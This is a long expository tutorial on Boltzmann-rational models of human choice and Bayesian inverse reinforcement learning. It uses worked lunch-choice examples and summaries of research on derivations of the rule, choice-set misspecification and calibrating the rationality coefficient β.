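# Boltzmann-rational models of human choice: inferring preferences from noisy choosers with limited planning depth

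## Inferring what someone wants from what they choose

A Boltzmann-rational model of choice uses what a person wants to predict what they will do. It gives better options higher probabilities, leaves worse options some probability, and has one adjustable number for how often the person errs. Economists and psychologists have long used such models to predict choices. Researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence also use them to infer a *reward* from observed choices, which is a number for each outcome that represents how much the person wants it.

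Inferring what someone wants from their choices requires an assumption about why they make mistakes. The Boltzmann model treats mistakes as random, so a person facing the same choice again might choose differently. But a person can also miss the best option because it lies further ahead than they planned, and then they will probably miss it again in the same situation. An observer who attributes such a mistake to noise or preference may infer the wrong reward.

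### Why watch instead of asking

For many tasks, nobody knows how to write down a reward for a robot. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), gave the example of driving, where it is hard to state exactly how the different things a driver cares about trade off against each other. Few drivers could say how many seconds of delay they would accept for an extra metre of distance from the car in front, yet they make that trade-off every time they drive.

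People also reveal what they want without being asked to demonstrate it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes someone who switches a robot off in a panic. Because the person could have left the robot running, the robot can treat the shutdown as a choice and infer that whatever it was about to do has a very low reward. If it treated the shutdown only as an order to stop, it would learn nothing for next time.

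Inferring the reward is more useful than copying the behaviour directly when circumstances change. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) points out that a robot that knows the reward can compute a new way of acting for a new environment. If a road closes, for example, the robot can use what it knows about the driver's trade-offs to choose another route, but a record of the driver's past turns is of little help.

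### A lunch hour in numbers

Suppose an office worker, Ana, leaves her building to find lunch. A sandwich bar is next door, and a noodle shop is past two crossings. Her *state* is her location, such as the office door or the first crossing. Her *actions* are the moves available to her in that state. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Say a sandwich has a reward of 6, noodles have a reward of 10, and each of the two walks between crossings has a reward of −1 because it is raining.

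Rewards that come later may count for less. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight. With γ = 0.9, Ana can compare her two first moves by their *Q-values*. A Q-value is the total reward expected from taking an action now and then following a stated way of acting, which here means carrying on to the shop she set out for:

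- Sandwich bar: 6
- Towards the noodles: −1 + (0.9 × −1) + (0.9 × 0.9 × 10) = 6.2

The noodles have a slightly higher value. If γ were 0.8, their value would drop to 4.6 and the sandwich's would be higher, even though Ana's tastes would be the same.

This example involves no chance, but the same description also covers tasks that do. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses golf as an example. The state includes the score and the position of the ball, an action is a choice of club and type of shot, and each shot has a reward of −1. A difficult shot may land in many places, so its Q-value is an average over them. Researchers call a task of this form a Markov decision process, which means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the person got there.

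Now suppose an observer who does not know Ana's rewards watches her buy the sandwich. If she plans the whole route with γ = 0.9 and never errs, the sandwich must be worth at least as much to her as the noodles after the walk and the delay. If her γ is 0.8 instead, the purchase is consistent with the original rewards, including 10 for the noodles. If she looks only one step ahead, she compares a sandwich with a wet walk, and the observer learns nothing about how much she values noodles. Because the conclusion depends on how Ana chooses, every method for inferring reward contains a model of the chooser, even when its designers do not discuss it. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this explicit by starting with a model that links the expert's policy to the reward, together with a prior distribution over rewards.

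### From choices to probabilities over rewards

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from observed behaviour in a task with many steps, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds a good policy for a given reward. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) posed the inverse problem for behaviour assumed to be optimal, and characterised the whole set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes the all-zero reward. As Ziebart, Maas and colleagues observed in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), any behaviour is optimal under this reward, because all policies are equally good when every outcome has a reward of zero.

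Even among sensible candidates, more than one reward can explain the same behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir described a small world where an agent keeps returning to one state. Its preferred action there leads at random back to that state or to one of two others. A high reward at any of the three would explain the behaviour. They concluded that the answer should be a probability distribution over rewards, since the data are rarely enough to identify just one.

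Bayes' rule supplies the distribution. The observer begins with a *prior*, the probability of each candidate reward before seeing the choice. Multiply each prior by the probability that a person with that reward would have made the observed choice. Then divide each product by the sum of all the products, so that the results add up to 1. These are the *posterior* probabilities:

P(reward | choice) = P(choice | reward) × P(reward) ÷ (sum of the same product over all candidate rewards)

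In a single-step example, Ana is ordering at a noodle counter. Her *choice set*, the options the observer assumes she is choosing among, is chicken and tofu. The observer considers two candidate rewards, one that gives chicken a value of 1 and tofu 0, and one that reverses those values. Most customers prefer chicken, so the observer gives the first candidate a prior of 0.7. The observer also assumes that people order the dish they like better four times in five. Ana then orders tofu.

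| Candidate reward | Prior | Probability of ordering tofu | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers chicken | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| Prefers tofu | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.63 |

The prior favored chicken, but after one order it is slightly more likely that she prefers tofu. If she orders tofu again the next day, the probability that she prefers chicken falls to about 0.13.

People who watch others seem to reason in roughly this way. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), showed sixteen observers animations of a mouse running to a piece of cheese. In one condition, the mouse always ran first to an unmarked spot in the middle of the box. After the first run, observers still expected it to take the direct route from a new starting place. With each further run, they grew more confident that it would go to the spot first. The simple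 goal of reaching the cheese had the higher prior, and only several observations could outweigh that prior.

Real tasks have far more than two candidate rewards, so the prior needs more thought. Ramachandran and Amir suggested a flat prior for an observer with no opinion, and priors concentrated near zero for worlds in which most states hardly matter. The computation also becomes heavy, because each candidate reward needs its own Q-values. They therefore sampled from the posterior with a method that needs only the ratio between two candidates' probabilities, which avoids summing over all the candidates. To choose its actions, the robot can average the rewards over the posterior and plan for that average. Ramachandran and Amir proved that this policy minimises the expected shortfall against the best policy for the true reward, provided that the posterior is the right one to average over.

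### One mistake is enough

The four-in-five figure in that example allowed for mistakes. If the observer instead assumes a perfect chooser, problems arise when Ana, who prefers chicken, points at the wrong dish on Monday. A perfect chooser with her reward would order tofu with probability zero, so the product for the true reward is 0.7 × 0 and its posterior is zero. No later evidence can raise it, because every later update multiplies that zero. On Tuesday she orders chicken, which rules out the other candidate as well, and applying Bayes' rule would require dividing zero by zero.

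Adding more candidates does not help much. If the observer adds one on which the two dishes are worth the same, it will survive both days, because an indifferent person may order either. The observer then becomes certain that Ana does not care which dish she eats, and will stay certain even if she orders chicken every day for the rest of the year. Jeon and colleagues treat each choice by a perfect chooser as a constraint that the chosen option's reward be at least as high as that of every alternative. When a person chooses inconsistently between options, the only rewards that satisfy these constraints are those that value the options equally.

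The usual remedy is the Boltzmann rule:

P(option) = exp(β × value of the option) ÷ (sum of exp(β × value) over the choice set)

The multiplier β is the *rationality coefficient*, and its inverse, 1/β, is the *temperature*; a high temperature means noisy choice. At β = 0, the values have no effect and every option is equally likely. At β = 1, each unit of advantage multiplies the odds of choosing an option by about 2.7, so Ana would order her preferred dish 73% of the time. The four-in-five assumption above corresponds to a β of about 1.39. As β goes to infinity, the probability of choosing the best option goes to 1, as with the perfect chooser. How noisy choice is at β = 1 depends on the units of reward, so that value has no special significance.

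With β = 1, Monday's slip does limited damage. Suppose Ana orders chicken at nine of ten lunches and tofu at the other. Each order shifts the odds between the two candidates by a factor of 2.7. The tofu order cancels one chicken order, and the remaining eight leave the observer at about 7,000 to 1 in favour of the correct conclusion, that Ana prefers chicken.

In a task with many steps, the observer uses the Q-value of each action in place of the value of each option, and multiplies together the probabilities of all the observed actions. Ramachandran and Amir stated the assumptions behind this multiplication: the person is trying to maximise total reward, and follows a policy that does not change over time or in response to earlier events. Each choice is then independent of the others, given the reward.

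The rule also implies that mistakes should be rarer the more reward they lose. At the office door, where the Q-values are 6.2 for noodles and 6 for the sandwich, a Boltzmann-rational Ana with β = 1 sets out for the noodles only 55% of the time. If the reward of noodles rises from 10 to 20, she should choose the sandwich only about once in 4,000 lunches. But if she looks only one step ahead, she will buy the sandwich almost every day in both cases, and an observer who assumes full planning will conclude that she doesn't like noodles very much.

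### Where the rule came from

The rule is older than its use for inferring reward. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce published the axiom behind it in 1959, in his theory of individual choice. The economist Daniel McFadden turned the idea into the multinomial logit model, a practical statistical tool that predicts choices from attributes such as cost. He credited the psychological work of Thurstone, Marschak and Luce in an article for ACCESS Magazine. In 2005 Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe wrote the probability of an action as proportional to exp(β × Q-value) and inverted it with Bayes' rule to infer goals. They were explaining how people understand one another, and their 2009 paper tested the account against human judgements in three further experiments. Ramachandran and Amir brought the same form to inverse reinforcement learning in 2007, using a different letter for β.

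Ziebart and colleagues applied the exponential rule to whole paths instead of single actions, so that a route's probability depends on its total reward. They fitted this model to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 77.3% for the action-by-action rule. The gain is small, and a model can predict routes well without recovering the driver's reward.

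Boltzmann rationality has since become the default. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, called it the most common model of noisy choice in machine learning and AI alignment, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts it as the standard model without further argument. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize this practice. They argue that people depart from the best choice systematically, partly because many everyday problems are too hard to solve exactly, and that a model whose only source of error is noise cannot represent these departures.

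Early experiments included a demonstrator with limited lookahead, but the limit posed little difficulty. Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on two simulated demonstrators in randomly generated worlds of 10 to 1,000 states. One had learned its policy by trial and error and had stopped short of the optimum. The other maximised expected reward over only a fixed number of coming steps. Their method assumed full planning, yet it recovered the rewards of both with substantially less error than Ng and Russell's algorithm. But they had set the number of steps only slightly below the full length of the task, so the second demonstrator missed very little.

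## Writing the choice rule

To learn from a choice, an observer uses the Boltzmann rule to calculate P(choice | reward) for each candidate reward. This probability, viewed as a function of the reward, is the *likelihood*.

Suppose the noodle counter adds a beef dish, and Ana orders tofu. Take β = 1. If tofu is worth 1 to her and the other two dishes are worth 0, the likelihood of her order is e ÷ (e + 1 + 1), or 0.58. If tofu and beef are both worth 1, it is e ÷ (e + e + 1), or 0.42. Tofu has the same value in both cases, but someone who liked beef just as much would often have ordered it, so Ana's order is evidence for the reward under which beef is worth 0. The inference therefore depends on which dishes Ana turned down, and the observer has to decide what those were before writing the likelihood.

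### Four derivations

Researchers have reached the exponential form from several starting points, and each needs its own assumption. Luce began with how choices from different menus should fit together. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues state his axiom, choosing x from three options has the same probability as first narrowing the three to a pair and then choosing x from the pair:

P(x from {x, y, z}) = P({x, y} from {x, y, z}) × P(x from {x, y})

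If we write the same equation for y and divide one by the other, we find that the odds between x and y do not depend on z. This property is called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. If Ana orders chicken twice as often as tofu when the counter sells nothing else, she must still do so after the counter adds beef. We can choose any option as a reference and define v(x) as the odds of choosing x over it. If every option has a nonzero probability of being chosen, the probability of choosing x from any choice set is v(x) divided by the sum of v over the set.

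*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) connects v to reward explicitly, by assuming that v is the exponential of the reward. For a single choice this assumption rules nothing out, because every positive number is the exponential of some number, but it becomes a restriction when rewards also have to add up along a route. The axiom is hard to check in full because, according to *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, Luce's result requires data from every possible menu, which most experiments and surveys cannot collect.

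Economists usually start from a person who always takes whatever looks best at that moment, but whose impressions are unreliable. Her perceived value for each option is its true value plus a random error. Bierlaire, in *Logit with multiple alternatives*, lists the conditions on the errors: they are independent of one another, and all come from the same extreme-value distribution, also known as the Gumbel distribution. If its scale is τ, an error falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x/τ)). Option i wins with perceived value t if every other option falls below t, so its total probability is an integral over t:

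P(i) = ∫ (1/τ) exp(−(t − Vᵢ)/τ) × exp(−Σⱼ exp(−(t − Vⱼ)/τ)) dt = exp(Vᵢ/τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ/τ)

The result is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1/τ, where Vᵢ is the true value of option i. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list models with randomly perturbed values as an alternative to Boltzmann rationality. These models differ from the Boltzmann rule when the errors have some other shape or are correlated.

This derivation assumes that the errors come from one person with one set of values. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) applies it to people who compare pairs of answers from a language model, and shows how it can fail when their choices are pooled. Suppose that, in the pooled data, answer A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two thirds of comparisons. The log-odds around this loop add up to 3 log 2, but differences in reward around any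 loop add up to zero, so no single reward function fits the data. Three people who rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB would produce roughly this pattern even if each of them followed the rule almost without error.

Jeon and colleagues derive the rule from Herbert Simon's idea that people *satisfice*, meaning that they settle for an option that is good enough. They model such a person as someone whose expected reward is a fixed amount ε below the best available. Many patterns of choice have the same shortfall. If chicken is worth 1, tofu 0.5 and beef 0, Ana falls short by 0.2 on average if she orders chicken 80% of the time and beef 20%, or chicken 60% and tofu 40%. If an observer knows only the shortfall, the principle of maximum entropy selects the most spread-out distribution with that shortfall, because any other would assume information the observer does not have. Here that distribution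 is 68% chicken, 24% tofu and 8% beef, which is the Boltzmann rule with β at about 2.1.

For a given reward and choice set, expected reward rises steadily with β, so each ε corresponds to exactly one β. As ε approaches zero, β goes to infinity. When ε equals the shortfall of someone choosing at random, β is zero, and for a person who does worse than random, β is negative. Jeon and colleagues conclude that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent, which is true under their definition of satisficing because it constrains only the average. Someone who takes the first dish worth at least 0.5 is also satisficing in Simon's sense, but if the menu lists tofu first, she will order tofu every time, which no value of β can reproduce.

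Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, treat deciding as work that a person has to pay for. Their example is an antelope that would be eaten before it had compared every escape route. The decision-maker starts with default probabilities p₀ and, by thinking, moves to new probabilities p. Ortega and Braun require that the cost of narrowing the possibilities down to an event depend only on the event's probability, that the costs of successive steps add up, and that less probable events cost more. Only a logarithm meets all of these conditions, so narrowing down to an event of probability P costs −(1/β) log P. The decision-maker then chooses p to maximise:

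expected reward − (1/β) × sum over options of p × log(p ÷ p₀)

The solution makes p proportional to p₀ × exp(β × value). This reduces to the ordinary Boltzmann rule if the defaults are equal for all options. At β = 0, the person chooses according to her defaults.

Leaving unequal defaults out of the choice rule can reverse the inferred preference. Suppose Ana would order chicken nine times in ten without thinking, although she values tofu one unit of utility more than chicken. With β = 1, she orders chicken 77% of the time. An observer who assumes equal defaults and the same β will infer that she values chicken about 1.2 units more than tofu.

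The values of the options are inputs to all four derivations. Gumbel errors disturb those values and information costs limit how closely the person follows them, but neither makes a reward three steps away harder to notice than one that is one step away. An observer who wants to model a limit on how far ahead the person looks has to build it into the values or the choice set.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and stop commands

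People give evidence of their rewards in many forms, and it is not always obvious what they were choosing between. For each form of evidence, Jeon and colleagues' *reward-rational choice* framework requires a choice set and a *grounding function*, which maps each option to something that has a reward, usually a *trajectory* (a complete sequence of states and actions). The Boltzmann rule then gives the likelihood.

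| Evidence | Options | Trajectory each option stands for | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | Itself | exp(β × reward of the one shown) ÷ sum of the same term over all trajectories |
| Comparison | The two trajectories on display, A and B | Itself | exp(β × reward of A) ÷ (exp(β × reward of A) + exp(β × reward of B)), if the person picks A |
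| Stop command | Switch off, or do nothing | Switch off: the path so far, then standing still. Do nothing: the robot's whole planned path | exp(β × reward of stopping) ÷ (exp(β × reward of stopping) + exp(β × reward of continuing)) |

The same framework covers less obvious evidence. A robot told not to go into the water could comply by never moving, but a person who wanted it to stay still would probably have said so. An untrodden carpet beside a well-used path suggests that the residents avoid walking on the carpet. To combine several kinds of evidence, the observer multiplies their likelihoods, using a separate β for each kind.

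Two reasonable descriptions of the same choice can give different likelihoods. Suppose a robot has a three-step plan whose steps are worth 1, 1 and −5 to its owner, and standing still is worth 0. She stops the robot after the second step. In the table's version, she chose between a total of 2 and a total of −3, and with β = 1 the likelihood of stopping is over 0.99. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, assume instead that the person sees the whole plan and chooses when to stop it. The totals at the four possible stopping points are 0, 1, 2 and −3, and the likelihood of the same stop is 0.66. The first two steps now count as evidence too, because she could have stopped the robot sooner. That inference is sound only if she looked at the plan in advance.

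Different kinds of evidence also narrow down the reward at different speeds. Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot that could ask for either a demonstration or a comparison in grid worlds where the reward depended on the colours of the squares. Demonstrations were more useful at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were more useful later, for fine distinctions. They treated each answer as a hard constraint, as if the person never made mistakes, so the best order may be different for people who do.

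### Choosing a trajectory when luck is involved

The demonstration row of the table treats a person as choosing a complete trajectory. This causes no problem when the result of every action is certain. Ghosal and colleagues point out that when chance plays a part, a person cannot choose a trajectory in advance, because she reacts to events as they happen.

Suppose a noodle stall opens one day in ten, at random. Ana can walk there for a lunch worth 10 if it is open and nothing if it is closed, or she can buy a sandwich worth 6. The walk has an expected reward of only 1, so under a choice rule over actions with β = 1, she buys the sandwich 99% of the time. A rule over whole trajectories includes "walk there and find it open" as an option worth 10, as if she could choose whether the stall is open, and the probability of buying the sandwich drops to 2%. Multiplying each trajectory's weight by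 the probability of its chance events raises the figure only to about 15%. An observer who uses either trajectory rule and sees her buy sandwiches all week will wrongly conclude that she does not care much for noodles, when she buys sandwiches because the stall is usually closed.

The usual solution is the action-by-action rule, with Q-values in the exponent. The observer still has to specify how the person will act afterwards. The *optimal Q-value* assumes the best possible action at every later step. Jeon and colleagues give this as a variant of their rule, and the comparison of Ana's first moves at the office door uses it.

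### Noise does not reverse a preference

With the Q-values held fixed, the Boltzmann rule preserves their order. The ratio of two actions' probabilities is

P(a) ÷ P(b) = exp(β × (Q(a) − Q(b)))

and for any positive β this is greater than 1 whenever a has the higher Q-value. More noise brings the ratio closer to 1, but never takes it below. Nor does it help if β changes from day to day, because an average of probabilities that all favour the better action also favours it.

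This limits what an observer can attribute to noise. If Ana buys the sandwich on most days over a long period, no positive β is consistent with a higher Q-value for the noodles. The observer must lower the estimated value of the noodles or change the assumption about how Ana plans.

The property applies to single actions, not to groups. If one dish is worth 1 and six others are worth 0, the best dish is the most popular at β = 1, but the other six together receive 69% of the orders. The property can fail even for single actions if the defaults are unequal, as Ortega and Braun allow.

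### Soft Q-values

Many methods use *soft Q-values*, which replace the assumption of perfect later choices with noisy ones. They come from a pair of equations, solved backwards from the end of the task:

soft Q(state, action) = reward + γ × expected soft V(next state)

soft V(state) = (1/β) × log(sum over actions of exp(β × soft Q(state, action)))

The optimal Q-value uses the highest Q-value available in the next state in place of soft V. If a state has more than one action, soft V is higher than the highest soft Q-value there, and the difference grows with the number of good actions. Ghosal and colleagues write soft V as the expected soft Q-value minus the expected log-probability of the action, which agrees with the equation here when β = 1.

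The extra amount has an interpretation in economics. Bierlaire's *Nested logit* gives the same expression, apart from a constant, for the value a person with Gumbel errors expects from the option that looks best to her. The more options she has, the more likely it is that one of them will look very good when she chooses.

Because of this bonus for having options, soft Q-values can make a worse first move more likely than a better one. Suppose Ana can turn left to a single noodle shop worth 1, or right to a food court with four stalls worth 0.5 each. If we ignore the walk and the discount, the optimal Q-values are 1 for left and 0.5 for right, so with β = 1 she turns left 62% of the time. The soft value of the food court is 0.5 + log 4, or about 1.9, so with soft Q-values she turns left only 29% of the time. The bonus is divided by β, so it shrinks as β grows, and the reversal disappears once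 β is above about 2.8.

In a task like this, without chance or discounting, soft Q-values give the same probabilities as the rule over whole trajectories. The noodle shop is still Ana's most likely destination, at 29%, against 18% for each stall. Only the ranking of the first moves has changed. An observer who watches her turn right 71% of the time and assumes optimal Q-values will infer that at least one stall is worth about 1.9 to her. The observer might also suspect that she cannot plan as far ahead as the noodle shop. A person who regularly sets off towards a worse destination may therefore have short lookahead, or she may value having several places to eat.

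Choosing between the two forms on evidence is difficult. In the taxi data, the rule over whole paths predicted routes only slightly better than the action-by-action rule, and drivers in one city may not be typical.

### Options that are nearly the same

Independence of irrelevant alternatives leads to wrong predictions when some options are near-copies of others. The University of Chicago's *Conditional Logit Models* (2023) illustrates this with McFadden's red bus and blue bus. If a commuter likes cars and buses equally, the Boltzmann rule gives each a probability of one half. If the bus company paints some of its buses another colour and the observer counts red and blue as separate options, the predicted probability of driving falls to a third, even though the new paint gives nobody a reason to drive less. The prediction is wrong because the Gumbel derivation requires independent errors,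 and a commuter who overrates the red bus one morning will overrate the blue one as well.

Economists often fix this by grouping the buses. In Bierlaire's nested version, the probability of driving is 1 ÷ (1 + 2ᵏ), where k is the rationality coefficient for choosing between car and bus divided by the coefficient for choosing between the two buses. If the coefficients are equal, k is 1 and the probability is one third again. As k approaches zero, the probability rises back toward one half.

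Grouping is harder for a robot that watches people move, because the possible trajectories form a continuum with no obvious groups. Bobu and colleagues proposed a model called LESS, which divides each trajectory's exponentiated reward by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is. They describe each trajectory by its *features*, such as its length and its distance from an obstacle, and measure crowding by adding up its similarity to all the others. Similarity falls with the distance between features, following a bell curve whose width they fit to a sample of trajectories. If there are four equally good routes and three are nearly identical, the Boltzmann rule gives each of the four a probability of 1/4. In Bobu and colleagues' illustration, LESS gives the distinct route 1/2 and each of the three similar ones 1/6.

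They tested this prediction on 80 people recruited online, and excluded three who failed an attention check. One group saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and two equally short routes, one on each side, and 47.5% chose the left route. Another group of 37 saw the same grid with two extra routes on the right, as short as the original and very similar to it. The Boltzmann rule predicted that only 23% of this group would go left, while LESS predicted no change from 47.5%. In the experiment, 41% went left, which differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. This is good evidence that near-copies attract fewer people than the Boltzmann rule implies. It is weaker evidence for LESS, because a test with 37 people could easily miss a difference of six percentage points. People also favoured one of the three right-hand routes, which neither model predicted.

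Bobu and colleagues used simulations to test whether a better model of choice also leads to better inference. They generated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each of the two models, Boltzmann and LESS, and inferred the reward from every set with both. Inference was more accurate with the model that had produced the data. LESS did worse on Boltzmann data, so its advantage depends on people choosing the way it describes. An observer using the Boltzmann rule learns too little from a demonstration with many similar alternatives, because they enlarge the rule's denominator, and too much from one with few.

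With real people the advantage was less consistent. Twelve volunteers guided a seven-jointed robot arm through three tasks that involved carrying a coffee mug, such as keeping it away from a laptop. The arm had too many possible paths to list, so the researchers approximated the denominator with random samples of paths and checked how much the inferred reward changed from one sample to another. On single demonstrations of the laptop task, LESS gave steadier results than the Boltzmann rule with samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths, and there was no significant difference at 300 or 1,000. When the researchers pooled all twelve people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann rule was steadier. They suggest that a few demonstrations in sparse regions dominated the Boltzmann inference, so it kept producing the same answer. The volunteers' true rewards were unknown, so the experiment could not show which rule's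 answer was closer to them.

### When the assumed choice set is wrong

An observer can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright packaging makes it the only one she notices, although a cheaper packet with more peanuts is on the same shelf. A robot that thinks she compared the two will infer that she likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

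They measured the damage in simulated grid worlds, where a person walks towards a goal and some squares contain lava. The person gave the best demonstration in her own choice set, and the robot interpreted it using a different one. The table gives the average *regret*, defined here as the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the true choice set. A negative number means the wrong set happened to increase the robot's reward.

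| Did the person have the best option? | The robot's assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Omits some of her options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options she did not have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Omits some and adds others | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options she did not have | 0.228 |
| No | Omits some and adds others | 2.059 |

Omitting options made the robot overconfident when the person had the best option, and adding options without omitting any made it underconfident. Average regret was close to zero for both. Freedman and colleagues proved that expected regret is zero if the person would choose the same thing from either set and each pair of sets is as likely as its reverse, because swapping the two sets then turns every loss into an equal gain. Real mistakes about choice sets are unlikely to be so balanced, since people tend to overlook particular options.

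The large figure in the last row comes from a minority of very bad cases; the median regret was zero in every row. In one such case, the person had two options, both through lava, and took the less bad one. The other options the robot assumed she had were all shorter and touched less lava, so it inferred the opposite of what she wanted: a long walk through as much lava as possible.

A smaller error in the choice set can also hurt the robot's performance. In another simulation, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, and so missed a path that avoided the lava. The robot assumed that she had considered and rejected that path, and its regret was 0.67.

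Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a choice set that is too large rather than too small, since this makes the worst kind of error less likely. That advice is reasonable if the person has probably noticed the best option. It would not have helped with the peanuts, where the robot mistakenly included a packet that the shopper never saw. It also would not help an observer who assumes that Ana considered the noodle shop before she bought her sandwich, if she never looked past the first crossing.

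## Setting the temperature

An observer who wants to use the Boltzmann rule needs a number for β, and choices alone cannot supply one. Suppose Ana orders tofu instead of chicken 73.1% of the time. Her odds are e to 1, so

β × (value of tofu − value of chicken) = 1

This holds if tofu is worth 1 unit more to her and β is 1, if it is worth 10 units more and β is 0.1, or if it is worth 0.2 units more and β is 5. Ana may care a great deal about lunch but barely read the menu, or hardly care and read it closely. A longer record of her orders gives a better estimate of β times the difference in value, but it can't separate the two.

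Assuming the wrong value of β often does no harm. If all the choices come from one person in similar conditions, and the robot puts no limit on how large rewards can be, β only sets the units of reward. A robot that assumes β = 1 when the true value is 2 will infer rewards that are twice their true size. Doubling every reward doubles every Q-value and leaves the best policy unchanged, so the robot will act as it would with the right β. The value of β matters when something else fixes the units, such as a prior, a second person's choices, or another kind of evidence.

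### When the scale is not free

Suppose the observer's prior allows only two possibilities: tofu is worth 2 more to Ana than chicken, or she values the dishes equally. The first is true and her β is 1, so she orders chicken by mistake with probability 0.119. An observer who assumes β = 5 would give that mistake a probability of 0.000045 under the true reward. An indifferent person would order chicken half the time at any β. One chicken order therefore shifts the odds towards indifference by a factor of 4.2 if the observer assumes β = 1, or about 11,000 if the observer assumes β = 5.

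Each tofu order shifts the odds back, by a factor of 1.8 at β = 1 and 2 at β = 5. It takes three tofu orders to outweigh a chicken order at β = 1, and fourteen at β = 5. Ana orders chicken about once in eight lunches, or seven tofu orders for each chicken order, so the observer who assumes β = 5 grows steadily more certain that she is indifferent. If the prior had allowed any gap, the same observer would have settled on a gap of 0.4 and correctly concluded that she prefers tofu.

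Assuming too low a β is much less harmful here. If Ana's β is really 5, she orders tofu almost every time, and an observer who assumes 1 needs about a fifth more orders than one who assumes 5 to become equally sure of the truth.

Pooling data from different people causes a different problem, because a single β cannot be right for all of them. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) constructs a case in which the preference inferred from the pooled data is the reverse of one that everyone shares. In a version set at the noodle counter, three colleagues all value chicken at 2, tofu at 1 and beef at 0. Each colleague always chooses from their own fixed pair of dishes.

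| Customer | Pair on offer | β | Chooses the better dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Chicken or tofu | 0.4 | 60% |
| Carla | Chicken or beef | 0.2 | 60% |
| Dev | Tofu or beef | 2 | 88% |

An observer who collects equally many choices from each of the three people and fits one reward with β = 1 will get about 0.98 for chicken, 1.11 for tofu and 0 for beef. Tofu ranks highest, although Ben, the only one who chose between tofu and chicken, usually chose chicken. Dev's careful choices put tofu far above beef, while Carla's careless ones put chicken only a little above beef, and the fitted reward is a compromise between the two. More data from the same people would not change the ranking.

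When a robot combines several kinds of evidence, overestimating β for one kind can make it outweigh the rest. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) infers a single reward from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stop commands, with separate noise parameters for each. In one test, a simulated robot received 1 demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stop signals in small grid worlds. The demonstrator was close to random, with a β of 0.1, but the robot assumed a β of 10. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is about the best possible, the robot's average score fell from 100 to 38 in one world and to 50 in another.

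With only the comparisons and ratings, the robot scored 92 and 82 in the same two worlds, so it would probably have done better to ignore the demonstration, although ten runs leave wide margins of error. Trusting bad comparisons did less damage. When the robot assumed a β of 5 for comparisons made at a β of 0.01, it still scored 90 in both worlds if the other evidence was sound. With comparisons alone, its score fell from 59 to 47 in one world and from 80 to 20 in the other. These two drops overstate the harm done by a wrong β, because comparisons at β = 0.01 are nearly random, and no assumption about β could have made them useful.

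### Measuring β on a known reward

Many researchers have left β out of the rule, which amounts to setting it to 1, or have picked a fixed value by rule of thumb. Ghosal and colleagues propose to measure it. In their calibration phase, the researcher tells the person which reward to pursue, for example how many points each colour of square is worth, and then collects demonstrations, comparisons or stop commands. Since the reward is known, β is the only unknown, and the estimate is the value that maximises the sum, over all the choices, of

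β × (reward of the chosen option) − log(sum over the choice set of exp(β × reward))

At the maximum-likelihood estimate of the inverse temperature, the average reward that the model predicts equals the average reward that the person obtained. Suppose two options always differ by 2 points and the person takes the better one 18 times out of 20. The odds are 9 to 1, so the estimate is (log 9) / 2, or 1.10. With one fewer mistake it would be 1.47, and with no mistakes it would be infinite. A short calibration can therefore produce a large overestimate by luck, so it seems wise to restrain the estimate with a prior.

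Ghosal and colleagues tested the idea in grid worlds where the reward depends on the colours of the squares. They limited the robot to 1,000 candidate rewards so it could compute the posterior exactly. For each type of feedback, a simulated person gave five responses for each of four calibration rewards, then five for a new reward that the robot had to infer. The robot planned using the average reward under its posterior. Its regret was the true reward it lost compared with the best plan, scaled to be comparable across rewards.

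When the simulated people followed the Boltzmann rule, the fitted β gave almost the same regret as the true β for demonstrations, comparisons and stop commands. The default of β = 1 did much worse when people were noisier than this value implies, but did little harm when they were less noisy. The researchers found a similar pattern in a simulated driving task.

### Why a low guess is safer

Ghosal and colleagues offer three propositions to explain this asymmetry. The most important one limits the likelihood of a mistake. If a choice earns less reward than the best option, its likelihood under the true reward is at most exp(−β × shortfall), where the shortfall is the difference in reward. This limit shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. For Ana's chicken order, which has a shortfall of 2, the limit is 0.135 at β = 1 and 0.000045 at β = 5.

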